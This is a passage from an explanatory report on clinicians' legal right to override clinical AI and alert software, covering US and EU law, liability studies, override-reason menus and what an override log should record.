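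The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes the bill as it stood in July. That version would bar hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in such work. Existing regulators would enforce these rules, with the medical boards handling violations by physicians.

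Much depends on what counts as a reasonable step, which a regulator or court would have to decide. A hospital that takes 40 minutes to lift a hard stop at night may not be doing enough. It is also unclear whether punishing a nurse for an override would break the law. A nurse who expects to be disciplined arguably hasn't kept the ability to use independent judgement. But legislators put an explicit ban on retaliation in a separate bill, which suggests they didn't expect AB 1979 to provide one.

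The June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) barred employers from retaliating against a worker providing direct patient care "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," the software's output. The worker still had to meet the standard of care, the level of skill and care expected of a reasonable professional in the same position. Workers could take complaints to the state's Labor Commissioner, who enforces employment law.

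The bill also dealt with lawsuits by patients. Under existing California law, a company that develops or uses AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it can argue that a clinician should have caught the mistake. AB 2575 would have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that a clinician's failure to override was a "superseding cause", a later event that ends their own liability. They could still have argued that the clinician shared the blame, so the clause would not have cleared the clinician.

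Liz Ortega, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, described the problem as a "double bind". In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, Ortega says that workers get the blame if they follow a mistaken system and risk retaliation if they override it. The nurses' association added that nurses have a professional duty to speak up for patients. Ortega's account came from conversations with health workers, which can show that the fear exists but not how often hospitals punish people for overrides.

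Hospitals, health plans and the California Medical Association, which represents physicians, opposed AB 2575. They argued in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override without review. They also warned that a hospital could face liability for responding to a clinician's error through peer review or discipline.

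The June text doesn't support the strongest form of this objection, because the word "solely" and the clause on the standard of care would have let hospitals discipline someone for careless work. But the override and the careless work may be the same act. If a nurse dismissed a correct sepsis alert without examining the patient, the hospital would say it was punishing the failure to examine, and the nurse would say it was punishing the override. Someone would have to decide whether the nurse's care was good enough.

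Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, summarises Newsom's veto message. He argued that the retaliation clause would have the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond the office's expertise. This is a reasonable objection to the procedure but a weak argument against the protection, because a future bill could have the commissioner refer the clinical question to a licensing board or a panel of nurses and doctors. Bihorac notes that the message doesn't discuss the clause on lawsuits, so Newsom's view of it is unknown.

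The Senate refused to pass the bill on 28 August, with 18 votes for, 10 against and 12 senators not voting, and then agreed to reconsider it, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026). A bill of this kind needs 21 votes, so the first vote fell short, but the bill passed soon afterwards.

California's nurses still have some legal protection despite the veto. State law bars health facilities from retaliating against staff who report concerns about the quality of care. This gives some protection to a nurse who overrides the software and also files a report, though an override alone may not count as a report. Newsom also signed a law that, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), prohibits employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone. That would help a nurse whom software had automatically marked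 down for too many overrides, but it would help much less if a manager had read the software's score and agreed with it.

### The federal Right to Override Act

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a broader bill, the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997), in the U.S. Senate on 9 October 2025. It went to the Senate's health committee, and there is no sign that it has moved since. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

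The bill defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" the output of an AI decision-support system. It is unclear whether this includes modifying a recommendation, as when a doctor orders half the recommended fluid. The definition of AI is wide enough to include algorithms based on clinical guidelines, so many rule-based alerts would count. The bill would apply to people who make coverage decisions for health insurers as well as those who treat patients.

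Under the bill's text, an employer that uses such a system would have to:

- let professionals override it "in a timely manner" when they judge, within their scope of practice, that this is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law;
- train them in how to override it, when an override is appropriate, and what the system's limitations and possible biases are;
- set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including any union that represents the staff, to meet at least every three months and advise on policy.

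The employer's policy would also have to restrict the sharing of data on individuals' overrides. The bill doesn't define "timely" in minutes, so the rule would apply differently to a stroke and a routine blood test. A hospital that made nurses wait an hour for permission to question a treatment might struggle to show that this was timely. The bill doesn't widen anyone's scope of practice, so a nurse who may not prescribe drugs couldn't use an override to prescribe one.

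Employers could not punish a professional for an override that meets these conditions. Banned punishments would include dismissal, a more burdensome schedule, the loss of admitting privileges and a bad performance review. The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 for each violation and up to $769,870 for each repeat violation. Workers could also sue for up to three times their losses. The Department of Health and Human Services would enforce the duties on policy, training and the committee.

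The hospitals' objection to AB 2575 applies more strongly to this bill. The bill protects an override that is appropriate "in the judgment of the health care professional", so it might protect a sincere but poor decision. A hospital might break the proposed law if it ranked clinicians by their unresolved alerts, as Penda did, and used the rankings in annual reviews, even if it was trying to correct a real problem. The hospital would want some way to act if experts judged most of its clinicians' responses to alerts unjustified, as they did in the later Penda trial.

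One compromise would protect the person who overrides from punishment but still let clinical colleagues review the decision and require training. The federal bill makes this difficult for individuals, although it still lets employers review how well the AI performs. It would not protect anyone from a malpractice claim.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias and interpret their output. Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system in any particular situation, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to stop it safely. These requirements mostly concern what overseers are technically able to do.

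Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that Article 26 requires hospitals that use an AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They argue that hospitals therefore need to train staff well before the duties apply, because clinicians can't oversee a system whose likely errors they don't understand. In an EU study they cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready. Fines for breaking the main high-risk duties, including the duty to keep logs, can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

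The EU AI Act doesn't require every user to have the authority to override a system. A hospital could probably comply by making the duty physician responsible for oversight and giving the bedside nurse no power to override. For the same reason, Article 14 doesn't clearly rule out a hard stop that only a pharmacist can lift. EU whistleblower protection covers people who report violations of the Act, but the Act doesn't specifically ban punishing someone for an override.

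These duties were due to apply in August 2026, the date Dennstädt and colleagues give. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists by name, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Hospital software can fall into either group or neither.

| Hospital use | Likely status | Main duties apply from |
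|---|---|---|
| Recommending a diagnosis or treatment, if the software is a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment | High-risk as a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Triage of emergency patients | High-risk, listed by name | 2 December 2027 |
| Allocating tasks to staff by their behaviour or personal traits, or monitoring their performance | High-risk, listed by name | 2 December 2027 |
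| Drafting a roster from contracted hours and required cover alone | Probably not high-risk | None of these duties |
| Scheduling patients' appointments | Usually minimal risk | None of these duties |

A triage tool can also be a medical device, in which case both routes may apply. The date for devices is uncertain because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to remove medical devices from the group that the high-risk duties cover directly.

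A small difference can also decide whether staff software is a listed use. A program that gives the night shift to whoever is due one isn't obviously using a personal trait, but one that learns which nurses work fastest and sends them the patients who need the most care almost certainly is. A listed use is exempt if the software does only a narrow procedural task or otherwise doesn't materially affect the decision, unless it profiles individuals.

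Many of the medication alerts described in earlier sections may fall outside the Act. Its definition of AI covers only systems that infer how to produce their output, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A nurse in Europe could therefore gain a legally supported way to overrule a machine-learning sepsis score but not a simple allergy alert. The US federal bill would probably cover both.

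### Blame for following and blame for overriding

A clinician can harm a patient by following a wrong AI recommendation or rejecting a right one. In a malpractice case, the court normally asks whether the clinician met the standard of care. The AI's advice doesn't settle this, but it can influence how a jury sees the decision.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a written case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some read that an AI system had missed it too, some read that the AI had found it, and the rest read nothing about AI. All of them then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

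In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it. The radiologist was clearly worse off for disagreeing with an AI that was right, and got little or no protection from agreeing with one that was wrong. The cancer case showed the same pattern, with a smaller gap.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how liability might affect a clinician who cares only about avoiding blame. As in the rule for defaults, let *p* be the probability that the recommendation is right. Let *F* be the cost to the clinician of following a wrong recommendation and *R* the cost of rejecting a right one. The expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F* from following and *pR* from overriding, so overriding is safer for the clinician only when

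*p* < *F* / (*F* + *R*).

If *F* is 50 and *R* is 73, the threshold is about 41%. When the two errors harm the patient equally, the best threshold for the patient is 50%. Fear of a lawsuit would therefore discourage overrides only in a fairly narrow range, when the clinician thinks the recommendation has a 41% to 50% chance of being right.

Workplace discipline can widen that range a lot. If a nurse risks discipline for a mistaken override but not for obeying a mistaken alert, as Beebe described, and this doubles *R*, the threshold falls to about 26%. The nurse will then follow many recommendations that are probably wrong. A ban on retaliation would raise the threshold again, even if it did nothing about lawsuits. This seems to me the best argument for a bill like AB 2575, although the calculation assumes that harm from either error is equally likely to lead to a claim.

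The experiment also suggests a simple remedy for the legal part of the problem. Some participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms. In the brain-bleed case, where the radiologist had rejected a correct AI finding, this lowered the share siding with the patient from 73% to 49%, which would put the threshold back at about 50%. In the cancer case the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance. A hospital that knows how often its system raises false alarms could at least make that figure available to a court.

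An earlier experiment found a different asymmetry. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended something unusual, they were not similarly lenient towards a physician who rejected the advice and gave standard care. Standard care therefore seems to be a weaker defence in court when the AI has recommended something else.

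Participants in both experiments read short summaries on their own. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The results are therefore better evidence of what clinicians have reason to fear than of how courts will rule.

Under the Shenzhen ward's own rules, a clinician who overrides a correct recommendation is liable for any resulting harm. The developers are liable if someone proves a design flaw or inadequate training data, or if they failed to fix a known error. If the AI and the clinician were both wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review the case together.

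As written, the first of these rules depends on whether the AI turned out to be right, regardless of whether the clinician had good reason to disagree. Suppose a physician withholds fluids because the patient has a dialysis catheter, and tests later show that the patient needed them anyway. The decision may have been sensible given what the physician knew then. The American bill handles this better because its test is the professional's view "at the time of the override".

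Developers may soon carry more of the legal risk in Europe. A revised EU directive treats software as a product for liability purposes and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients will be able to seek compensation from the software's maker without proving negligence, though they will still have to show that the software was defective and caused them harm. The directive doesn't stop them from suing the clinician as well.

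### Who prevails when instructions conflict

Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and is the final authority on how to operate it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any flight rule as far as the emergency requires, but must afterwards send the regulator a written report if it asks for one.

Hospitals have no exact equivalent. A nurse, a charge nurse, a junior doctor, a consultant and a pharmacist may each have authority over part of a patient's care, and the most senior of them may be at home. Software can add an instruction that conflicts with one a person has given.

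A Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002 after this kind of conflict. The planes were approaching each other at the same altitude. The only controller on duty in the Zurich control room was handling two workstations and noticed the danger less than a minute before the collision. The controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later the two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate with each other, issued instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend.

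The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their machine, so both aircraft descended. All 71 people on board the two planes died. The Russian crew had noticed and briefly discussed the contradiction. German investigators found that the international rules on which instruction to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Russian airline's own manual gave controllers the leading role. The year before, two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other after one crew obeyed a controller instead of the machine.

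International rules now require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system even when a controller instructs them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports following the system, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the risk of collision has passed.

Aviation settled conflicts between collision-avoidance systems and air traffic controllers largely in favour of the systems. The systems on two aircraft choose opposite manoeuvres, which only works if both crews follow them. The systems also react faster than a controller, who may be working from older radar data. A sepsis alert, by contrast, doesn't coordinate with any other system, and the nurse at the bedside often has newer information than the software does.

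Hospitals can learn from Überlingen to decide the order of precedence beforehand. In Hart's case, a physician happened to be close enough to settle the argument. A written rule could have required staff to pause the protocol when anyone at the bedside reported a specific contraindication, until a named physician decided. It could also list exceptions, such as a cardiac arrest, in which staff continue the protocol unless the team leader stops it.

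Hospitals need a similar rule for software tools that give conflicting advice. A sepsis tool may recommend a large volume of fluid while a kidney alert on the same screen warns against it. A nurse who follows one must override the other, and if the tools came from different suppliers, they may never have been tested together.

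## Asking for a reason

A nurse who holds back fluids because of a kidney alert has overridden the sepsis tool, and the software may then prompt the nurse for a reason. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, list four purposes hospitals have for collecting these reasons. A recorded reason can show later, perhaps in court, that the prescriber knew about the risk. It can save the pharmacist a phone call. Having to give a reason may make the prescriber reconsider, and the collected reasons can help developers improve the alerts.

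Requiring a reason therefore both influences the decision and collects information, and these purposes can conflict. The requirement probably has most influence when the answer takes some effort and colleagues will read it, but people are more likely to answer honestly when answering is quick and nobody will hold the answer against them. A doctor whose real reason is "I haven't met this patient yet" may choose "benefit outweighs risk" if a lawyer could one day read the record.

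### How a required reason changes decisions

The best evidence on whether asking for a reason influences clinicians comes from a trial of antibiotic prescribing in Boston and Los Angeles, published in 2016. The researchers randomised 47 primary care practices, with 248 clinicians, to different combinations of three measures for 18 months. In one, called "accountable justification", rule-based software asked for a written reason when a clinician prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection. The reason went into the patient's record. If the clinician wrote nothing, the record would state "no justification given". The clinician could avoid the question by cancelling the antibiotic. The other two measures were a list of alternative treatments and a monthly email that compared clinicians with the best performers.

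The trial measured how often visits for illnesses that antibiotics don't help, such as colds, flu and acute bronchitis, ended in an antibiotic prescription. With accountable justification, the share fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. It also fell at the control practices, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the requirement accounted for about 7 percentage points of the fall (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). The emails accounted for about 5 points, and the list of alternatives had no clear effect. *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* (Hedt and Gersema) reports a reduction of 16 to 18 points compared with the control group, but those figures are the total falls, before subtracting the 11-point fall at the control practices.

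A smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, tested the same three measures. Prescribing for these illnesses fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across the whole pilot, and none of the measures made a clear difference. All the clinicians had completed a training module and knew they were in a study, which may have been enough to lower the rate.

In the main trial, much of the effect disappeared after clinicians were no longer asked for justifications. Hedt and Gersema report that in the 12 months after the trial, prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among clinicians who had been asked, while at the control practices it fell from about 14% to 12%, so the gap shrank from about 8 percentage points to about 2. Among clinicians who had received the emails, prescribing rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%, perhaps because careful prescribing had become part of how they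 saw themselves. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, the researchers advised institutions to consider using such measures long term. They also cautioned that the participants were volunteers.

Asking clinicians for a reason is well suited to antibiotics for colds, because there are few good reasons to prescribe them. Like other kinds of friction, it would help less where clinicians are often right to override.

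A newer trial, *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026), combines accountable justification with a machine learning model that estimates each patient's risk of an opioid overdose. The researchers randomised primary care practices to usual care, a passive risk flag, or the flag with prompts. One prompt asks for a justification when a clinician starts an opioid, orders a high dose, or combines an opioid with a benzodiazepine sedative. Clinicians can dismiss it, but it returns at the next visit where it applies. If they give a reason, it does not appear again for three months.

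This means clinicians who answer get fewer interruptions, although a meaningless answer may have the same effect. Gellad and colleagues expect results from the trial by mid-2027. Practices with the justification prompts also get a prompt to prescribe naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, so the trial won't isolate the effect of having to give a reason.

### What people answer

Most hospital systems ask clinicians to pick a reason from a menu, which is quicker than writing a justification and may influence them much less. Wright and colleagues collected data on 3.1 million drug-interaction alerts from 2016 at ten US sites. Clinicians overrode 93% of alerts at the two sites that required a reason for every override, and 90% at the eight where a reason was optional. Hospitals differ in many other ways, but these figures show no sign that a compulsory menu discourages overrides.

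Each site offered between 3 and 100 reasons, for a total of 177 different ones, which Wright and colleagues sorted into 12 categories. Three categories made up 78% of the answers: "will monitor or take precautions", "not clinically significant" and "benefit outweighs risk". About three quarters of the answers came from the two sites that required a reason, so the totals mostly describe those sites.

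Of the 177 reasons offered, 89 had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant" and "Barrett's esophagus". Many sites used one list for every kind of medication alert, in some cases because their software allowed only one. Clinicians chose an irrelevant reason 84,911 times, about 4% of answers. Careless answers were at least this common, since a clinician who clicks at random will often pick a plausible reason.

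Wright and colleagues recommend shorter menus, which should help, but menu length can't be the whole problem. Where a reason was optional, clinicians at the site with 100 choices gave one for 12% of overrides. Two sites offered three choices, and clinicians gave a reason for 8% of overrides at one and 82% at the other. The way the menus looked on screen might explain the difference, but the study didn't record it.

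Even a relevant answer may give little information. "Will monitor" made up 40% of the answers, but it is a promise rather than a reason, and at nearly all the sites the clinician then had to order the monitoring separately. Other clinicians chose "defer to pharmacist", although the software didn't necessarily notify the pharmacist. In about 12,000 cases the clinician agreed with the alert but overrode it, for example because they planned to stop the other drug. In some systems clinicians couldn't stop that drug from the alert, so they had to override the alert first and remember to stop the drug afterwards.

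Free text can be even less informative when clinicians have to fill it in. Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, examined 291,890 overrides of rule-based alerts at six US veterans' medical centres. Prescribers had to type a reason when they overrode a "critical" alert, but 53% of those entries were blank, probably because the software accepted a space as an answer. Reviewers with pharmacy training judged only 20% of the entries, including the blanks, useful to a pharmacist deciding whether to dispense the drug. They rated "patient has been taking combination" as not useful unless the prescriber added that the patient had tolerated it.

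*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a 2022 study of two Saudi hospitals, found a similar pattern when staff could choose reasons from a menu. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, which only repeats that someone overrode the alert. They typed their own text for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC". In the US primary-care study *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, prescribers chose "other" for 98 overrides and explained only 18 of them.

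### Overriding and deferring

Some answers suggest that the clinician hadn't decided yet. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied a rule-based alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert appeared when a doctor opened the patient's chart at one of 15 primary care clinics in 2021 and 2022. It proposed a blood pressure drug and a blood test, both already ticked. To continue, the doctor had to accept, choose an override reason, or click "remind me next visit".

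The alert fired 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6%) and deferred it 182 times (14.6%).

| Response | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Override: will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 |
| Override: will review chart | 188 |
| Override: will discuss with patient | 179 |
| Override: will order different dose | 11 |
| Override: other | 81 |
| Defer: remind me next visit | 182 |

The three most common override reasons, which doctors clicked 650 times in total, all describe something to do before deciding. If those clicks count as deferrals, doctors deferred the alert in 67% of cases and overrode it in 7%. Postponing was often sensible, because the alert appeared before the doctor had examined the patient. But someone who saw only the 59.6% override rate might conclude that most doctors disagreed with the advice.

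Many doctors later followed the alert's advice. In the randomised trial of this alert, 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw it got an order in line with that advice, compared with 34.6% under usual care. Blood pressure also fell more in the alert group.

Doctors typed 98 comments, and many gave reasons that weren't on the menu. Some said the patient had reacted badly to the recommended drug. One wrote that the patient didn't have kidney disease. Others wrote that a specialist was managing the problem or that the patient's blood pressure was normal at home. One complained about the timing: "Never met him yet. This field is too early." Another typed "x". The comments can reveal faults in an alert, but they can't show how common each problem is because they come from people who felt strongly enough to type something.

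Doctors could defer with the reminder button without giving an explanation, and Samal and colleagues suggest that some may have used it as a workaround. Doctors deferred again in 18 of the 182 cases, sometimes over several visits. Still, four times as many chose an override reason.

### Sorting the reasons

Comparing hospitals is difficult when each has its own list. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, proposed a common classification for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). They drew on 30 articles and on lists from health systems and software companies, then revised their draft after interviews and a sorting exercise. It has six main groups:

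- the recommendation doesn't apply to the patient;
- it arrives at the wrong time or reaches the wrong person;
- the recipient doubts the evidence;
- the recipient worries about the effect on the patient's health;
- it conflicts with the patient's preferences or values;
- it is impractical, for example because of cost or transport.

The classification also covers software that advises patients directly, although the researchers found no studies of why patients override such advice. They kept "patient refuses" apart from the six groups because it doesn't include the patient's reason. A patient who can't get a lift to the hospital needs different help from one who fears the test.

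The categories were meant for analysis and were too wordy for a screen. *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2025) turns the 28 subcategories of a revised version into short phrases such as "Previously tolerated", "Not my role" and "Awaiting ____". The software's developer fills in the blank beforehand with, for instance, "lab results". Hospitals can change the wording and still compare results, as long as each phrase still maps to the same subcategory. The report also advises respectful wording, because patients increasingly read their own records.

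Between the two versions, "patient has a contraindication" moved from the first group to the fourth. Either group is reasonable, but comparisons between hospitals using different versions would be misleading. The phrases are based on a few interviews and the working group's comments, so a hospital should test them with its own staff.

Twenty-eight choices are too many for a busy clinician. A shorter menu could separate answers that need different follow-up. The examples below are adapted from responses to the kidney-disease alert.

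| Choice on screen | Example | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The patient doesn't have kidney disease | Ask which entry is wrong and send it for correction |
| Known exception | The drug once made the patient's face and throat swell | Record the exception and stop recommending that drug |
| Patient preference | The patient refuses another tablet | Ask why, if the patient is willing to say |
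| Already done | A kidney specialist has seen the patient | Link to the visit and close the alert |
| Disagree | The doctor accepts a higher blood pressure in a frail patient | Offer a comment box and send the comment to whoever maintains the alert |
| Not now | The doctor wants to repeat the measurement | Set a time and a person for the decision |

Wright and colleagues group "inaccurate warning", "does not apply to patient" and "disagree with recommendation" under "not clinically significant". On the short menu these would be three separate choices, each handled by different people. "Will monitor" is deliberately left off the menu because Wright and colleagues recommend letting clinicians order the monitoring from the alert itself, instead of only saying they will do it.

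Nobody has tested this menu, and it would need changes for some alerts. For example, it has no option for a treatment that the hospital can't provide or the patient can't afford. A hospital could check for careless clicking by varying the order of the choices. If "wrong data" is popular only when it comes first, the answers are of little use.

### When only an override needs a reason

Asking for a reason only when someone overrides makes accepting the cheaper response. As in the rule for defaults, *p* is the probability that the recommendation is right, and *W* and *O* are the harms from following a wrong one and rejecting a right one. Let *c* be the cost to the clinician of giving a reason, measured on the same scale. A clinician who weighs all of these will override only when *pO* + *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means when

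*p* < (*W* − *c*) / (*W* + *O*).

Suppose that accepting a wrong recommendation and overriding a right one each do 1 unit of harm. If giving a reason takes no effort, the clinician overrides whenever the recommendation is less than 50% likely to be right. If the effort of giving a reason, *c*, is equivalent to 0.2 units of harm, the threshold falls to 40%. If each error does 10 units of harm, the same effort lowers the threshold only to 49%. A required reason should therefore distort minor decisions most, especially when the clinician is in a hurry and *c* feels large.

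A hospital that studies only override reasons will also miss careless acceptances. In the kidney-disease study, Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor had apparently signed a drug order from the alert by mistake. One patient noticed an unfamiliar drug on a visit summary and wrote to the doctor, who cancelled the order. The doctors had to give reasons for overriding the alert but not for signing these orders.

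If the software's recommendations are right 99% of the time, a small push towards accepting them will usually help the patient, so there isn't always a good reason to treat accepting and overriding equally. The push is harder to justify when the software is often wrong, or when nobody knows how often it is wrong.

One alternative is to ask about a random sample of acceptances as well. Suppose clinicians accept 800 recommendations and override 200, and each reason takes ten seconds to give. Asking about every override takes about 33 minutes. Asking about a random fifth of all responses takes the same time and removes the extra time that overriding requires, but yields only 40 override reasons instead of 200. If the hospital asks about every override and a few acceptances, it gets reasons for both, but accepting still takes less time on average. The question also has to be hard to answer without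 looking at the patient's record. "Which finding supports this treatment?" meets this requirement better than "Do you agree?"

Optional comments add little effort to accepting or overriding an alert, and those left on the kidney-disease alert show how informative they can be. But at the eight sites in Wright and colleagues' study where a reason was optional, clinicians gave one for only 37% of overrides, even though it usually took just a click.

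The hospital could instead require reasons only where the stakes are high. Under the formula, the distortion is smallest when a mistake would be serious, which is also when a pharmacist or reviewer has most use for the explanation. But the high-stakes group has to be small. The veterans' centres required reasons only for critical alerts, yet these made up 72% of the overrides, and most of the reasons were left blank.

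No published trial seems to have compared these arrangements. The antibiotic trial asked for reasons only when clinicians went against the advice, and the overdose trial does the same. A direct test would randomise clinicians to give reasons for overrides only, for a sample of both overrides and acceptances, or for neither. It would also need to include some recommendations known to be wrong, to show whether asking for reasons improved decisions or just increased agreement. Until someone runs such a trial, it would be sensible to combine optional comments with required reasons for a short list of dangerous overrides.

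### What a deferral can borrow from a bypass permit

Process plants sometimes have to temporarily switch off, or bypass, a safety function, for example to test a sensor without shutting the plant down. IEC 61511, the international standard for these safety systems, allows the plant to keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures keep the risk acceptable. Someone must authorise the bypass, and staff must log it. Under industry guidance and site procedures, the authorisation is often a permit that names the approver and states the reason, the compensating measure and when the bypass ends. The outgoing shift then tells the next one which bypasses are still open.

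Handover matters because the people who know about a temporary arrangement leave at the end of their shift. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, day-shift workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and hadn't put it back. The official inquiry concluded that the night shift had probably started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. The resulting leak led to explosions and a fire that killed 167 people.

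A hospital deferral is usually a smaller matter than a bypass, since it postpones one recommendation for one patient. It is closer to shelving, in which control-room operators silence an alarm for a limited time before it returns automatically. Some parts of a bypass permit still suit a deferral, but others would take too long.

| Part of the permit | Routine deferral | Urgent care |
|---|---|---|
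| Named authorizer | The clinician's login is enough | Getting approval first could delay treatment; a colleague can review the decision later |
| Stated reason | One click | Ask once the patient is stable |
| Compensating measure | Only if waiting is risky, such as a repeat blood test | Start monitoring at once, with no form to fill in |
| Expiry | A date or an event, such as a test result | Minutes, after which the alert goes to a second person |
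| Handover | Show open deferrals to the next clinician | Tell the next nurse or doctor in person |

Expiry is the most useful part to borrow, but how long a deferral should last depends on the risk. "Next visit" may be soon enough for slightly raised blood pressure, but not for a suspected infection. Some systems let users snooze a recommendation for as long as a year, according to the 2024 report by Boxwala and colleagues. In the overdose trial, deferring the naloxone prompt moves it to a sidebar for 24 hours. To prevent clinicians from using repeated deferrals to override a recommendation without giving a reason, a hospital could also require them to accept or override it after the second deferral.

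Wright and colleagues recommend requiring a clinician who chooses "defer to pharmacist" to pick a particular pharmacist, who must then review and approve the order. This would be too slow in an emergency, when the clinician should be able to act first and explain afterwards, as a pilot can.

A full permit makes more sense when a hospital relaxes a safeguard for many patients at once. According to RaDonda Vaught, Vanderbilt did this when it told nurses to override the drug cabinets. The overrides in effect bypassed the pharmacist's check. A permit would have required a named manager to set an end date and decide how to protect patients in the meantime, such as by storing paralysing drugs separately.

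## What the override log records and who may see it

Records from the drug cabinet in Nashville showed that RaDonda Vaught had used the override function to take vecuronium. To understand why, an investigator would also need to know what Vaught had searched for, which warnings the screen displayed and how many overrides the patient's care had already required. An override log should let someone who wasn't there work out what the software recommended, what the user saw and did, and what happened to the patient.

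### One complete entry

The entry below is invented. It is based on Adam Hart's case and assumes that the hospital had connected its sepsis flag to a draft order for fluids.

| Field | Example entry | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Patient 20871, draft order 5512 | Where to find the rest of the record |
| Recommendation | Possible sepsis; give 1.8 litres of fluid into a vein | What the software proposed |
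| Confidence | Sepsis risk 71% (alerts start at 60%); no figure for the fluids, which come from a fixed protocol | How sure the software was, and of what |
| Version | Sepsis model 4.2, fluid protocol revision 7 | Whether an update has already fixed the problem |
| Inputs | Blood pressure 82/48 at 14:02; temperature 38.6°C; weight 60 kg; kidney disease: no entry | What the software had to go on |
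| Display | Risk score and draft order, shown to the bedside nurse at 14:05:05; no kidney warning | What the nurse could have known from the screen |
| Default | Opt-in; the order waits for approval | What would have happened if nobody had responded |
| Response | User N-318 declined at 14:06:40, after 95 seconds | Who responded, how, and how fast |
| Reason | "Wrong data"; comment: "Has dialysis catheter, not in record" | Why the nurse disagreed |
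| Final action | No large volume of fluid; a physician ordered dopamine at 14:11 and the nurse started it at 14:16 | What the patient received |
| Outcome | Blood pressure 104/60 at 15:00; no fluid in the lungs within 24 hours; tests confirmed sepsis on day 2 | How the patient did |

The 71% confidence figure is easy to misread. It is the estimated risk of sepsis, which the patient did have. A reviewer who read it as confidence that the patient needed fluids would blame the model for a mistake in the protocol.

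If the adviser is a language model, the log should keep the question, the exact text the model produced, and any documents it retrieved, because the model may answer differently if asked again. The version record should also cover the hospital's standing instructions to the model, because changing them can change the advice as much as switching to a new model would.

The log should keep a copy of the inputs as they were when the software made its recommendation. If a clerk adds kidney disease to the patient's record the next morning, anyone who opens the record after that will think the software recommended the fluids despite having that information.

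Response times are only rough evidence of attention. The nurse may have spent the 95 seconds examining the patient or looking for a colleague. A two-second response to a long message is stronger evidence that the user didn't read it, although they may have read the same message an hour earlier.

Someone has to add the patient's outcome to the log later, and it is better to decide beforehand what to look for and when. A reviewer who already knows that the patient died will find it hard to judge the override fairly.

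### Recommendations that nobody overrode

Suppose the log contains 40 overrides with the comment "on dialysis". If the software recommended fluids for 44 dialysis patients, staff caught the problem nearly every time. If it recommended them for 400, up to 360 patients may have received fluids that could harm them. A hospital that logs only overrides can't tell these situations apart, and in the second, its log omits the accepted recommendations it most needs to examine.

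The log should give an ignored recommendation its own value, such as "no response", and record when and to whom the system displayed it. Otherwise a draft order that nobody opened looks the same as one that a nurse rejected.

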